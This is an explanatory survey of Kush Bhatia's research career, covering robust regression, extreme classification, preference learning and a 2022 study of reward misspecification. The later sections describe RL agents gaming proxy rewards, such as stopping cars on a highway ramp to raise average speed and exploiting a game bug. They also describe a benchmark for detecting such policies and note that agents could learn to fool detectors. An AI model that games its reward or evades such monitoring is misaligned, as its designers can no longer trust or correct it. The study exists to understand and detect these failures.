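# Kush Bhatia's research career at Microsoft Research India, UC Berkeley and Stanford

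## Education, posts, advisers and co-authors

Kush Bhatia is a machine-learning researcher who worked at Microsoft Research in Bangalore, earned a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022 and then published with Christopher Ré's group at Stanford University. In AI safety, Bhatia is known mainly for a 2022 study with Alexander Pan and Jacob Steinhardt on reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in its scoring rule but fails to do what its designers wanted.

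### From Delhi to Stanford

The fullest account of Bhatia's early years is Bhatia's own two-paragraph biography in the notice for an online talk, *Learning When Objectives Are Hard to Specify* (Bhatia, 2022). The talk was on 13 January 2022 at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a computer science institute. The biography begins with a computer science degree at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi and an undergraduate thesis under Parag Singla, but gives no years for either. A 2016 article in a computer vision journal by Dinesh Khandelwal, Bhatia, Chetan Arora and Singla may have grown out of the thesis, though the only evidence is Singla's involvement in both.

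Bhatia then spent two years at Microsoft Research Bangalore with Prateek Jain and Manik Varma, working mainly on robust regression (fitting a numerical relationship when some of the data are wrong, possibly because an adversary corrupted them) and extreme classification (choosing the few labels that fit an item from a set of thousands or millions). Bhatia gives the length of the stay but not its dates. The *Kush Bhatia* entry in dblp, a large computer science bibliography, lists the first papers with Jain and Varma in 2015 and the first with Berkeley colleagues in 2018, which suggests that the Microsoft years fell somewhere between 2014 and 2017. Publication years are an imprecise guide, since a paper with Jain and Varma on very small neural networks came out in 2018 and another with Jain in 2019, when Bhatia was already publishing with a Berkeley adviser.

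By January 2022 Bhatia was a PhD candidate in computer science at Berkeley, advised by Peter Bartlett, who works on the mathematical theory of learning, and Anca Dragan, who works on how robots and people interact. Bhatia's doctoral thesis, *Learning when Objectives are Hard to Specify*, has the same title as the Chicago talk. It is in the University of California's online repository, and dblp lists its year as 2022. The start of the doctorate, in 2017 or 2018, is again only inferred from the first Berkeley papers.

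The evidence that Bhatia worked at Stanford comes from email addresses in a paper. *TART*, a 2023 paper on in-context learning (a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights), lists Stanford computer science addresses for Bhatia, Avanika Narayan and Christopher Ré, and a Cornell address for Christopher De Sa. The addresses show Bhatia's department but not the post. Bhatia was most likely a postdoctoral researcher, as people who join a professor's group straight after a doctorate usually are, but a research scientist or long-term visitor could have the same address. The move probably happened in 2022, since Bhatia's first paper with Ré, on ways of prompting language models, appeared as a preprint that October.

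### The publication record

dblp lists 50 entries for Bhatia up to October 2024, comprising 22 conference papers, two journal articles, 25 preprints and the thesis. Many works appear twice, first as a preprint and then as a conference paper. Merging the versions leaves 29 papers and the thesis. A second bibliography, *Kush Bhatia* in the csauthors database, lists at least 32 entries for 2015 to 2024. It includes the thesis, lists three works twice and omits one paper from 2019. Apart from these differences, the two records agree. Half of the conference papers appeared at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

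Sorting the 29 papers by the senior people on them gives a fair outline of the career.

| Senior co-author | Papers | Years | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parag Singla | 1 | 2016 | Computer vision |
| Prateek Jain | 6 | 2015–2019 | Robust regression, extreme classification, small neural networks |
| Peter Bartlett or Anca Dragan | 8 | 2018–2023 | Statistics and control theory, then human objectives |
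| Christopher Ré | 8 | 2022–2024 | Mostly language models |
| None of these | 6 | 2020–2023 | Mixed, half of it on rewards and human feedback |

Sorting the papers this way also helps check that none are by another Kush Bhatia. Twenty-three were written with a supervisor or senior colleague from the career path above. Of the other six, two are with Steinhardt and one is with Yi-An Ma, both of whom also wrote with Bhatia, Bartlett and Dragan together. The remaining three share no co-author with any other paper: one on online learning with Karthik Sridharan, one on traffic routing with Pranjal Awasthi, Sreenivas Gollapudi and Kostas Kollias, and one on training language models from human feedback with Gabriel Mukobi and others. All three fit Bhatia's interests at the time, and nothing about them suggests they are by a different person.

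Bhatia is listed first on 12 of the 29 papers, but it is hard to tell from this who did what. On the three robust regression papers from 2015 to 2017, the names are in alphabetical order, which puts Bhatia ahead of Jain and Purushottam Kar regardless of what each contributed. On TART, Bhatia and Narayan declared equal contributions. Pan is the first author on the reward hacking study.

### From statistics to human objectives

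After Jain, Bhatia's most frequent Microsoft-era co-author is Kar, with four papers. Varma, whom Bhatia names in the biography, is on two. These papers are about how to fit a model when some of the data is bad or when there are very many possible answers. In all of them, the goal of learning is fixed in advance and the difficulty is in reaching it.

Bhatia's first Berkeley papers were on similar topics. In 2018 Bhatia, Aldo Pacchiano, Nicolas Flammarion, Bartlett and Michael Jordan published an algorithm for a standard matrix problem in which the data arrive as a stream. With Dhruv Malik, Ashwin Pananjady, Koulik Khamaru, Bartlett and Martin Wainwright, Bhatia also studied how well a program can tune a controller without computing derivatives. In Bhatia's first paper with Dragan, also from 2018, Sandy Huang, Bhatia, Pieter Abbeel and Dragan studied how a person can come to trust a robot to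 the right degree. They presented the paper at a robotics conference.

From 2020, Bhatia's research centred on the question of what people want, and his work on it depends on a few terms. The **objective** is what a learning system is meant to achieve, as judged by the people it serves. For example, the parents of a child using an app that picks arithmetic exercises want the child to understand fractions. A program cannot train on that wish directly. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, the designers therefore supply a **reward function**, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and the agent learns to collect as large a total as it can.

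Suppose the designers award one point for every exercise the child gets right. This is a **proxy reward**, the stand-in that the agent trains on. The **true reward**, what the designers care about, would be closer to the child's marks on unfamiliar problems a month later, which are slow and costly to collect. At first the two rise together, because a child who is learning gets more answers right. But the surest way to earn points is to set very easy exercises, and an agent that searches hard enough will find this strategy. The points then keep rising while the child learns nothing. The mismatch between the two rewards is called reward misspecification, and when the agent exploits it, that is called reward hacking.

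The designers could also try to learn the reward function from the parents, for instance through pairwise comparisons, in which parents see two lessons and say which was better. Nobody would have to write a formula, but the designers would have to make new assumptions about the parents. A tired parent may answer carelessly, and a parent who cares about both progress and enjoyment may have no single ranking to report. In his thesis abstract, Bhatia similarly criticizes existing methods for depending on simplifying assumptions about how people represent their objectives and how they respond to questions about them. The thesis covers both learned and hand-written rewards.

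Bhatia's co-authors also changed, though more slowly than the subject of the research. Bartlett and Wainwright, from the theoretical side, and Pananjady were still co-authors on the 2020 paper about preferences with several criteria. Steinhardt joined Bhatia, Bartlett and Dragan on a paper in 2021, then wrote the reward hacking study with Pan and Bhatia, and in 2023 wrote a paper with Bhatia and Wenshuo Guo on learning rewards from data. Joey Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied how errors in the assumed model of human behaviour affect such learning. Bhatia also kept publishing in statistics, including a 2022 preprint with Nikki Lijing Kuang, Yi-An Ma and Yixin Wang on approximate Bayesian inference. In the Chicago biography, Bhatia put the work at the intersection of statistics, optimization and machine learning, and singled out the alignment of models' objectives with those of humans.

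### Language models at Stanford

The break in 2022 is sharper. Bhatia's eight papers with Ré all date from that year or later, and none of the Berkeley or Microsoft co-authors is on any of them. Mayee Chen is on five and Narayan on three. Most of the papers are about how to prompt language models, what data to train them on, or how to make them cheaper to run. Ré's lab has a strong engineering side. On a Stanford page, Ré describes its work as "the next generation of AI systems" and lists AI kernels, the low-level code that runs models on chips, among its current projects. Hermann Kumbong, a PhD student listed on that page, wrote a 2024 paper with Michael Zhang, Bhatia and Ré on a form of attention that needs less computation. Attention is the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another.

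A 2023 paper from Bhatia's time at Stanford, led by Sarah Hooper, is about medical images rather than language models. In October 2024, Vishnu Sarukkai, Bhatia, Ré and others posted a preprint on using a language model to help produce reward functions, a problem Bhatia had also studied at Berkeley.

### The present post

No reliable public source lists Bhatia's current employer. Bhatia's last documented affiliation is a Stanford computer science address from 2023. Two preprints with Ré followed in October 2024, which suggests that the tie to the group lasted at least until then, but dblp does not record where authors work. The bibliographies end with those preprints, and the dblp record runs only to 22 December 2024.

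*Gemini 2.5*, Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues), lists a "Kush Bhatia" among well over a thousand authors, but doesn't give their posts or teams. It also lists five of Bhatia's earlier co-authors: Awasthi and Gollapudi from the routing paper, Arun Suggala from the 2019 paper on robust regression, Gellért Weisz from a reinforcement learning paper of the same year, and Azalia Mirhoseini from a 2023 paper with Ré's group.

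That makes it only somewhat more likely that this is the same person. A list this long will share a few names with the past co-authors of almost any well-published machine-learning researcher, and Bhatia is a common surname; the list also includes a Tanuj Bhatia and a Parul Bhatia. Even a certain match would leave Bhatia's present post open. Mirhoseini is also on the Gemini list, yet Ré's page names Mirhoseini as co-adviser to two current Stanford PhD students. A move to Google after Stanford is a reasonable guess, but only a profile or paper giving Bhatia's affiliation would confirm it.

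## Work on corrupted data and very large label sets at Microsoft Research India

Bhatia had two papers at NeurIPS in 2015. One, with Prateek Jain and Purushottam Kar, is about robust regression. The other, with Himanshu Jain, Kar, Manik Varma and Prateek Jain, is about extreme classification. In both areas, the usual method relies on an assumption that often fails for real data.

### Fitting a line to corrupted data

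Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. Squaring gives large errors a lot of weight, so a single extreme value can pull the whole fit towards it. In *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015) assumed that each response y equals w·x + b, where x is the list of inputs, w is the true coefficients, and b is a corruption that is zero for most data points and can be any size for the rest. The inputs are correct. Nobody knows which responses are corrupted, and finding both the best set of points to keep and the best fit to them is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

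Their algorithm, TORRENT, instead alternates between two easy steps. It fits all the points by least squares and keeps a fixed number with the smallest errors. It then refits to those, ranks all the points again, including the ones it dropped, and repeats until the errors on the kept points are negligible. Adrien-Marie Legendre had already recommended throwing out observations with unacceptably large errors in 1805, in the work that introduced least squares. The new part in 2015 was a proof of when this works with a finite amount of data.

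Suppose the inputs are 1 to 5 and the true rule is y = 2x, but someone has recorded the last response as 30 instead of 10. The first fit through the origin has slope 210/55, about 3.8. Its errors are 1.8, 3.6, 5.5, 7.3 and 10.9, so the algorithm drops the last point, which has the largest error. Refitting to the other four gives a slope of 60/30 = 2, and further rounds change nothing.

The same procedure fails if the last input is 10 and its response is recorded as 40 instead of 20. This corrupted point pulls the fitted line to a slope of about 3.5, so its own error is only 4.6, while the error at input 4 is 6.2. The algorithm drops the good point at 4, refits to a slope of about 3.75, and never drops the corrupted one.

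The proof therefore needs a condition that stops any small group of points from having too much influence. With one input variable, consider the points with the largest inputs, as many as the algorithm drops in each round. The sum of their squared inputs, multiplied by 1 + √2 (about 2.4), must be smaller than the sum of the squared inputs of all the other points. With several input variables, eigenvalues of the data matrix replace these sums. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the first example the two sums are 25 and 30, so the condition fails even though the algorithm finds the right answer.

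When the condition holds and the algorithm drops at least as many points as there are corruptions, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round and the estimate converges to the true coefficients. Bhatia and colleagues proved that, with enough Gaussian inputs, the condition holds with high probability as long as the algorithm drops fewer than 1 in 65 points. This limits the tolerated corruption to about 1.5% of the responses.

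This is a small share, but the guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees all the inputs, the correct responses and the true coefficients before deciding which responses to change and by how much. Earlier methods could tolerate corruption of nearly all the responses, but only if the corruptions did not depend on the data. No method can work against this adversary once half the responses are corrupted, because the adversary can move half the points from y = 2x onto y = 5x, leaving no way to tell from the data which line is the real one.

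The experiments tested easier conditions than the theory covers. Bhatia and his co-authors chose both the corrupted points and the corruptions at random, so the tests don't show how TORRENT does against an adversary who chooses them deliberately. With 50,000 input variables and about 40% of responses corrupted, a hybrid version that mixes full refits with faster gradient steps was more than 20 times faster than the best L1 solver, the main alternative at the time. In tests where only a few inputs mattered, another version recovered the coefficients with up to 70% of responses corrupted, while the L1 solver failed above 50%. This doesn't contradict the one-half limit, because random corruptions don't consistently fit a different set of coefficients.

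### An adversary who cannot see the data

Real measurements also carry ordinary noise, a small random error on every response. The 2015 guarantee then allows an error about the size of the noise, however much data there is. Statisticians want a consistent estimator, one whose error goes to zero as the data grow. Plain least squares achieves this on uncorrupted data.

An adversary who sees the data can keep the error from reaching zero by shifting a fixed share of the responses by amounts no larger than the ordinary noise, all tilting the fitted line the same way. The shifted points don't look like outliers, and collecting more data doesn't help because the same share of the new points is corrupted. In *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression*, Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019) give a lower bound on the error of roughly the corrupted share times the noise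 level.

Parameswaran Kamalaruban joined Bhatia, Jain and Kar for *Consistent Robust Regression* (2017), which gets around this by weakening the adversary. The adversary can still corrupt any responses by any amount, but must choose them without seeing the inputs, the coefficients or the noise. Corruptions chosen this way cannot all tilt the line in one direction, so with enough data their effects largely cancel. One example in the paper is a camera with a few dead pixels, whose errors are systematic but unrelated to the scene. Suggala and colleagues also list click fraud and fake ratings as applications. These seem more doubtful, because a fraudster may well look at the existing ratings before adding new ones.

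The 2017 algorithm, CRR, estimates each corruption and subtracts it, so every data point stays in the fit. In the five-point example with 30 as the last response, the first line misses that response by 10.9. CRR takes 10.9 as its first estimate of the corruption, subtracts it and refits all five points, which gives a slope of 2.83. The original response of 30 is 15.9 above this line, so 15.9 becomes the next estimate. The next two slopes are 2.38 and 2.17, approaching 2. TORRENT needs only one refit here, but on simulated problems with 1,000 input variables CRR was up to five times faster, partly because TORRENT kept changing which points it used.

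For Gaussian inputs, CRR's error shrinks roughly in proportion to the noise level times √(d/n), where d is the number of input variables and n the number of data points. This is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. The proof in the 2017 paper applies only when at most 1 response in 20,000 is corrupted. Bhatia and his co-authors said that they had chosen a readable proof over a sharp constant, and that CRR worked with far more corruption in experiments. Suggala and colleagues later gave its limit as 1 in 100, which is higher than the 2017 paper proved.

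*Consistent Robust Regression* presented CRR as the first efficient consistent method for the problem, and a conference reviewer agreed. The claim was probably too broad. The comparison table in the 2019 paper, which Bhatia and Jain co-wrote, cites a 2014 analysis and lists Huber regression as consistent with almost any share of corruption. Huber regression is slower, and the 2014 analysis needs far more data (about the square of the number of input variables), so CRR was still an advance. A year before CRR, Bhatia, Jain and the same two colleagues had also used hard thresholding in *Efficient and Consistent Robust Time Series Analysis* (2016), which dealt with series in which each value depends on the ones before it and some are outliers.

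The 2019 paper, by Arun Suggala, Bhatia, Pradeep Ravikumar and Jain, also assumes a blind adversary but raises the tolerated share of corruption towards 100%. The one-half limit no longer applies, because moving points from y = 2x to y = 5x means adding 3x to each response, and a blind adversary doesn't know x. The correct line can therefore be the only one that many points fit, even when most points are corrupted.

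TORRENT cannot take full advantage of this. In a counterexample by Suggala and colleagues, the true slope is zero and the adversary adds 1 to 80% of the responses. If TORRENT starts from certain wrong slopes, it stays there even with unlimited data, because it drops a fixed number of points in each round. The new algorithm, AdaCRR, chooses its cut-off based on the errors. It sorts the points into bands by the size of their error and finds the first band with few points. It keeps everything below that band, drops everything above, and uses a slightly random cut-off for the points inside. With few points near the boundary, a small change in the fitted line hardly affects which ones it keeps, and the randomness helps it escape from bad solutions.

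The share of bad responses that AdaCRR can tolerate approaches 100% very slowly as the number of data points, n, grows. The main theorem allows all but a fraction C/log log n of the responses to be bad, where C is a constant. At a million data points, log log n is only about 2.6, and Bhatia and his coauthors don't specify C, so the theorem gives no usable figure for a real data set. AdaCRR also needs a rough estimate of the noise level, which they acknowledge can be hard to get.

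The result on heavy-tailed noise may be more practical, since extreme errors are common in such noise even when no one has tampered with the data. Bhatia and his co-authors treat the extreme part of the noise as if a blind adversary had added it. AdaCRR then works even for Cauchy noise, which has no defined average and is not covered by most earlier guarantees.

### Choosing from a million labels

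Wikipedia has more than a million categories, and an article belongs to only a few of them. Training a separate classifier for every category takes too much computation. The popular shortcut in 2015 was to compress the labels. Each article's labels become a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every category that applies, and the rows together form a matrix. If the matrix is close to low-rank, meaning every row is approximately a mix of a few hundred basic patterns, a program only has to predict the mix and can recover the labels from it.

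Rare labels make it hard to capture the label matrix with a few patterns. Common labels overlap in regular ways, so a few patterns can capture them. A label that appears on only three articles provides almost no information about the others, so it nearly needs its own pattern. In an extreme case with 300,000 labels, each on a single article that has no other label, the best 500 patterns would capture 1/600 of the matrix. Real data are less extreme, but rare labels are still a problem. In WikiLSHTC, a benchmark made from Wikipedia, about 300,000 of the 325,056 labels appear on fewer than five articles. Bhatia, Jain and colleagues found in *Sparse Local Embeddings for Extreme Multi-label Classification* (2015) that 500 patterns still left an error of 90%.

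Their method, SLEEC, gives up on reconstructing the whole matrix. It first groups the training items into clusters with similar features, such as the words in an article. Within each cluster, it finds the items whose labels overlap most with those of each item, and treats these as the item's neighbours. It then gives every item a short list of numbers, 50 of them on the large data sets, chosen so that

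z_i · z_j ≈ y_i · y_j

for neighbouring items i and j. Here y_i is the row of labels for item i, z_i is its short list, and y_i · y_j is simply the number of labels that the two items share. The approximation does not have to hold for pairs that are far apart, which leaves much more freedom to get the close pairs right. Finally, SLEEC learns a linear rule that predicts an item's short list from its features.

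To label a new article, SLEEC finds the closest cluster, computes the article's short list and looks up the training articles with the most similar lists. It then suggests the labels most common among them. A rare category no longer needs its own pattern, because if two of its three articles are among those most similar to the new one, its label gets two votes. Since the clusters can be unstable, SLEEC repeats the process with different random clusterings and combines the results.

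The table gives the share of test items for which each method's top-ranked label was correct. The exact sizes come from the preprint, *Locally Non-linear Embeddings for Extreme Multi-label Learning* (2015). LEML was the leading compression method, and FastXML, which Varma had developed with Yashoteja Prabhu, was the leading method based on decision trees.

| Data set | Labels | Training items | SLEEC | LEML | FastXML |
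|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki10 | 30,938 | 14,146 | 85.5% | 73.5% | 82.6% |
| Delicious-Large | 205,443 | 196,606 | 47.0% | 40.3% | 42.8% |
| WikiLSHTC | 325,056 | 1,778,351 | 55.6% | 19.8% | 49.4% |
| Amazon | 670,091 | 490,449 | 35.1% | 8.1% | 33.4% |
| Ads-1M | 1,082,898 | 3,917,928 | 21.8% | could not run | 23.1% |

SLEEC's lead over LEML is largest on WikiLSHTC and Amazon, where rare labels are most common, which fits the authors' explanation. To check whether the clustering alone was responsible, they gave LEML the same clusters, but a single run of SLEEC on WikiLSHTC still beat ten combined runs of the clustered LEML. SLEEC's advantage over FastXML is much smaller, at most about six percentage points, and on Ads-1M FastXML is more accurate for the top label, though SLEEC does better over the top three and top five. The authors' claim to the highest accuracy on even the hardest data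 sets is therefore a little too strong. SLEEC may also have lost some accuracy because it ignores the labels when it forms its clusters, a weakness that *The Emerging Trends of Multi-Label Learning* (2020) points out.

SLEEC took 8 milliseconds to label a WikiLSHTC article, compared with 279 for LEML and 0.5 for FastXML. In *FastGRNN* (2018), Aditya Kusupati, Manish Singh, Bhatia, Ashish Kumar, Jain and Varma also aimed for efficient prediction. They built a neural network that could recognize the phrase "Hey Cortana" with a 1-kilobyte model.

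SLEEC's scores are now of historical interest. *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction* (2026) reports that deep networks, many built on pretrained language models, have replaced the methods of that period. For sets of millions of labels, *MATCH* (2026) cites models that arrange the labels in a tree and use attention to pick out the relevant parts of a text. It also describes a 2025 system by Tabatabaei and colleagues that uses one model to retrieve candidates from several thousand labels and a large language model to choose among them. Some newer systems still search for nearby points in a shared space, as SLEEC did, but they compare the text with descriptions of the labels. They can therefore assign a label that no training item has, which SLEEC could not do because it copies its labels from training items.

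## Doctoral work at Berkeley on objectives that are hard to specify

In the abstract of the 2022 Chicago talk, Bhatia describes the alignment problem as making what a learning system optimizes match people's objectives and values. A major obstacle is that people struggle to say precisely what doing a task well means. The usual workaround is to infer the objective from human feedback. In the thesis, Bhatia questions the assumptions about how people hold objectives and how they respond to questions, as well as a third assumption, that the learner's hypotheses can represent what people want. Bhatia examines what happens when each assumption fails, before turning to hand-written rewards.

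### When none of the learner's rules fits

A program that learns to recognize roadside objects usually treats all mistakes as equally bad, even though misreading a stop sign is far more dangerous than misreading a postbox. This is a problem only when none of the rules the program can choose from gets everything right, because it then has to make some mistakes and needs information about which ones do less harm.

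Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, measured the damage as regret:

regret = U(best available rule) − U(chosen rule)

Here U is the average value, to the people concerned, of the decisions a rule makes. Suppose stop signs and postboxes are equally common, recognizing a stop sign is worth 1, recognizing a postbox is worth 0.1, and every available rule gets one of the two wrong. The rule that recognizes stop signs has an average value of 0.5 and the rule that recognizes postboxes has an average value of 0.05, so choosing the postbox rule means a regret of 0.45.

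Ordinary pairwise comparisons don't help with this choice. Each one compares two labels for a single object, for instance whether it is better to call it a stop sign or a postbox. The answers reveal the correct label for every object but not which labels matter most. However much data the learner collects, it still has to guess between the same two rules, so the regret stays constant.

Bhatia and his co-authors therefore proposed asking about several situations at once. In a k-comparison, a person sees k situations with two sets of decisions and says which set is better in total. Their algorithm, Comptron, uses the answers for a kind of binary search. With k = 8, the first question is whether getting four postboxes right is worth more than getting two stop signs right. If the person picks the stop signs, a postbox is worth less than half a stop sign, and the next question compares four postboxes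 with one stop sign. The regret from not knowing the values then shrinks in proportion to 1/k, and no method has a better worst-case rate for two-way decisions.

But the questions get harder as k grows, and Bhatia and colleagues acknowledged that the answers might become noisier and more biased. They left that for future work. A second version of Comptron handles random errors by repeating each question, but repetition wouldn't remove a person's consistent bias.

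### When people don't act as the model predicts

A program can also learn through inverse reinforcement learning, in which it watches a person do a task and tries to find the reward function that best explains their actions. This requires a model of how people act for a given reward function. In the standard model, people choose with some randomness but pick better actions more often. Real people also make systematic errors, such as underestimating inertia or giving too much weight to the near future. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate the model has to be in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

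In the worst case, even a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward very wrong. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they proved that a person could differ from the model as little as one likes in every situation and still have a true reward far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. If the data include a joystick push to 0.371, the person in the proof has a special liking for 0.371 but not for 0.370 or 0.372. This quirk hardly affects behaviour overall, but the program bases its inference on those recorded actions.

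Hong, Bhatia and Dragan thought such a person unlikely, and proved a more hopeful result under an extra condition:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

The true reward has parameters θ* and the inferred reward has parameters θ̃. D is the average difference (a KL divergence) between the model's choices and the person's, in the situations the person actually encounters. Halving D halves the bound. The constant c comes from the strong log-concavity condition, which roughly means that preferences don't reverse as a reward grows. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. The condition doesn't always hold, and the paper includes a simple navigation problem that violates it.

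The experiments used small grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played the game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the program's model closer to this behaviour, the inferred reward became more accurate. This is encouraging, but each experiment inferred only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the last test replaced the human with a single policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained to imitate all ten players. The bound also covers only the error in the reward, and Hong and colleagues note that in some environments a small error in the reward can cause a large loss in performance.

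### When a single ranking hides what people want

Suppose people compare two self-driving policies. On safety, A beats B 90% of the time, and on comfort, B beats A 80% of the time. The designers want a choice that wins at least 30% of comparisons on each criterion, whichever option it faces. Neither policy meets this requirement on its own, because A wins only 20% of the comfort comparisons and B wins only 10% of the safety comparisons.

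Choosing A 60% of the time and B otherwise does pass. An option counts as winning half the time against itself, so the mix scores 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32% against B on comfort, and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34% against A on safety. Its other two scores are well above the limit. Any share of A between one half and two thirds would pass.

Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, call such a mix a Blackwell winner, after David Blackwell's work on games with several kinds of payoff. The designers specify a target set of acceptable scores, and the Blackwell winner is the mix whose worst result against any opponent comes closest to that set. A winner exists even when no mix can reach the target. This would happen if the designers asked for 40% instead of 30%. The best mix would then use A about 57% of the time and fall about 7 percentage points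 short on each criterion.

The older approach uses only people's overall preferences and looks for a von Neumann winner, a choice that no option beats more than half the time. It assumes that support for a mix is the average of the support for its parts, so a mix of two options can never beat both. Bhatia and colleagues make this assumption only within each criterion. They also proved that some Blackwell winners cannot be found by giving each criterion a weight and adding up the results.

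The researchers tested the idea on simulated driving. Fifty people compared five policies overall and on five criteria, including aggressiveness and collision risk. Policy C won overall and under all nine sets of weights they tried for the criteria. The researchers then computed Blackwell winners, which were mixes of the policies, for two target sets fixed in advance, and collected another 41 responses comparing these mixes with the original policies. One mix, mostly of policies E and C, beat C with 66% support, but C beat the other mix with 71%.

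The reported p-value for the successful mix is 0.03. Since Bhatia and colleagues tried two mixes, a cautious reader might double this to 0.06, which would make the evidence suggestive but not strong. The result also depended heavily on the target set, and the researchers did not settle how to choose a good one.

### The 2022 study of reward hacking

Designers can avoid these problems by writing the reward function themselves, but then they may write the wrong one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens as agents get better at maximizing a flawed proxy reward. Examples of reward hacking were already common, but few researchers had systematically studied when it occurs.

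Bhatia and his coauthors used four simulated environments. In the traffic environment, an agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID environment, it tightens or loosens social distancing rules in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose environment, it gives insulin to a virtual patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents of different sizes on each, and scored the agents on the true reward. The largest neural networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

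The nine proxies differ from the true reward in three ways. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance, for example by penalizing sharp acceleration too little. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing in too small an area, so a city that monitors traffic only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

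| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall as models grew? | Was there an abrupt shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
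| COVID | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The clearest example is a highway merge. The designers want short commutes but reward the agent for high average speed. Smaller models merge their cars, which slows the highway traffic a little. Larger models stop their cars on the ramp, which raises the average speed but means those cars never finish their commutes. For example, if one car joins ten on the highway and all eleven drive at 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If it stays on the ramp and the other ten drive at 30, the average is about 27.

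Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt call an abrupt change like this a phase transition. Past a certain model size, the agent adopts a different strategy, the proxy reward jumps and the true reward drops. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to ensure safety, since the change may not be predictable from the trend. In the Chicago abstract, Bhatia also called phase transitions a possible challenge to safe deployment.

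The COVID and glucose cases are less clear-cut, and neither agent did anything as perverse as parking on a ramp. In the COVID simulation, larger models imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of illness. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, and it counts as a failure only because the true reward includes a political penalty for acting early. The larger glucose models reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, so they did worse for a patient mainly concerned about cost. Both cases show that a proxy can leave out something people care about.

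#### How far the results go

Three of the four phase transitions come from the traffic simulator, so there is little evidence on how common they are elsewhere. The five failures out of nine also don't show how often proxies fail in general, because the researchers designed the proxies themselves.

Model size is also an imperfect measure of capability, since a larger network does not always produce a better agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt therefore tried three other measures, each in one environment. On Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on the proxy that undervalues smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards both rose at first, but then the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. This result supports their account well, especially because increasing model size had done no harm with that proxy.

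The other two checks are weaker. Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic simulation, and more testing for infection lowered it slightly in the COVID simulation, but the proxy reward stayed about the same in both. Since the agents were no better at maximizing the proxy, it is less clear that stronger optimization caused the decline.

Riverraid also had a flawed proxy that did no harm as models grew. The researchers rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger models shot less but flew better, and scored more points because they passed more checkpoints. Some agents did exploit a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying. Together, the experiments support the claim that greater capability can make a flawed proxy harmful, but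 not that it generally will.

The researchers measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards early in training and again when the proxy reward was highest. It was usually positive both times, even where reward hacking occurred. The highway merge with speed as the proxy was the only case they tested with a negative correlation.

#### Detecting a bad policy

Designers often cannot observe the true reward, so the study also introduced a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have judged acceptable, and must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic. The benchmark has 74 policies from five traffic and COVID tasks, 38 of them problematic.

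The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. They combine these differences into one score. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt judged the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

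Each of the three baseline detectors scored below 60% on at least one task. One used the average Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and scored 88.9% on a traffic bottleneck task but only 45.2% on the COVID task. Another used the range of a different measure, the Hellinger distance, and scored 88.1% on the COVID task but only 57.1% on the merge task in which speed was measured too narrowly.

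Even the good scores are uncertain, because each task has only 10 to 23 policies. One author labelled the policies by their true reward, and the team left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made detection easier. A more basic problem is that a policy may differ from the trusted one because it is better. Pan and colleagues also warned that an agent trained against a detector may learn to fool it.

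#### Later work on reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reused the traffic, COVID and glucose environments to test a more exact definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy and true rewards to be positively correlated in the situations that policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy did. This sets a threshold for how bad a result has to be, which the 2022 study's definition lacks. It also helps explain the merge case, where higher speeds go with shorter commutes when cars drive normally, but not when an agent parks on the ramp.

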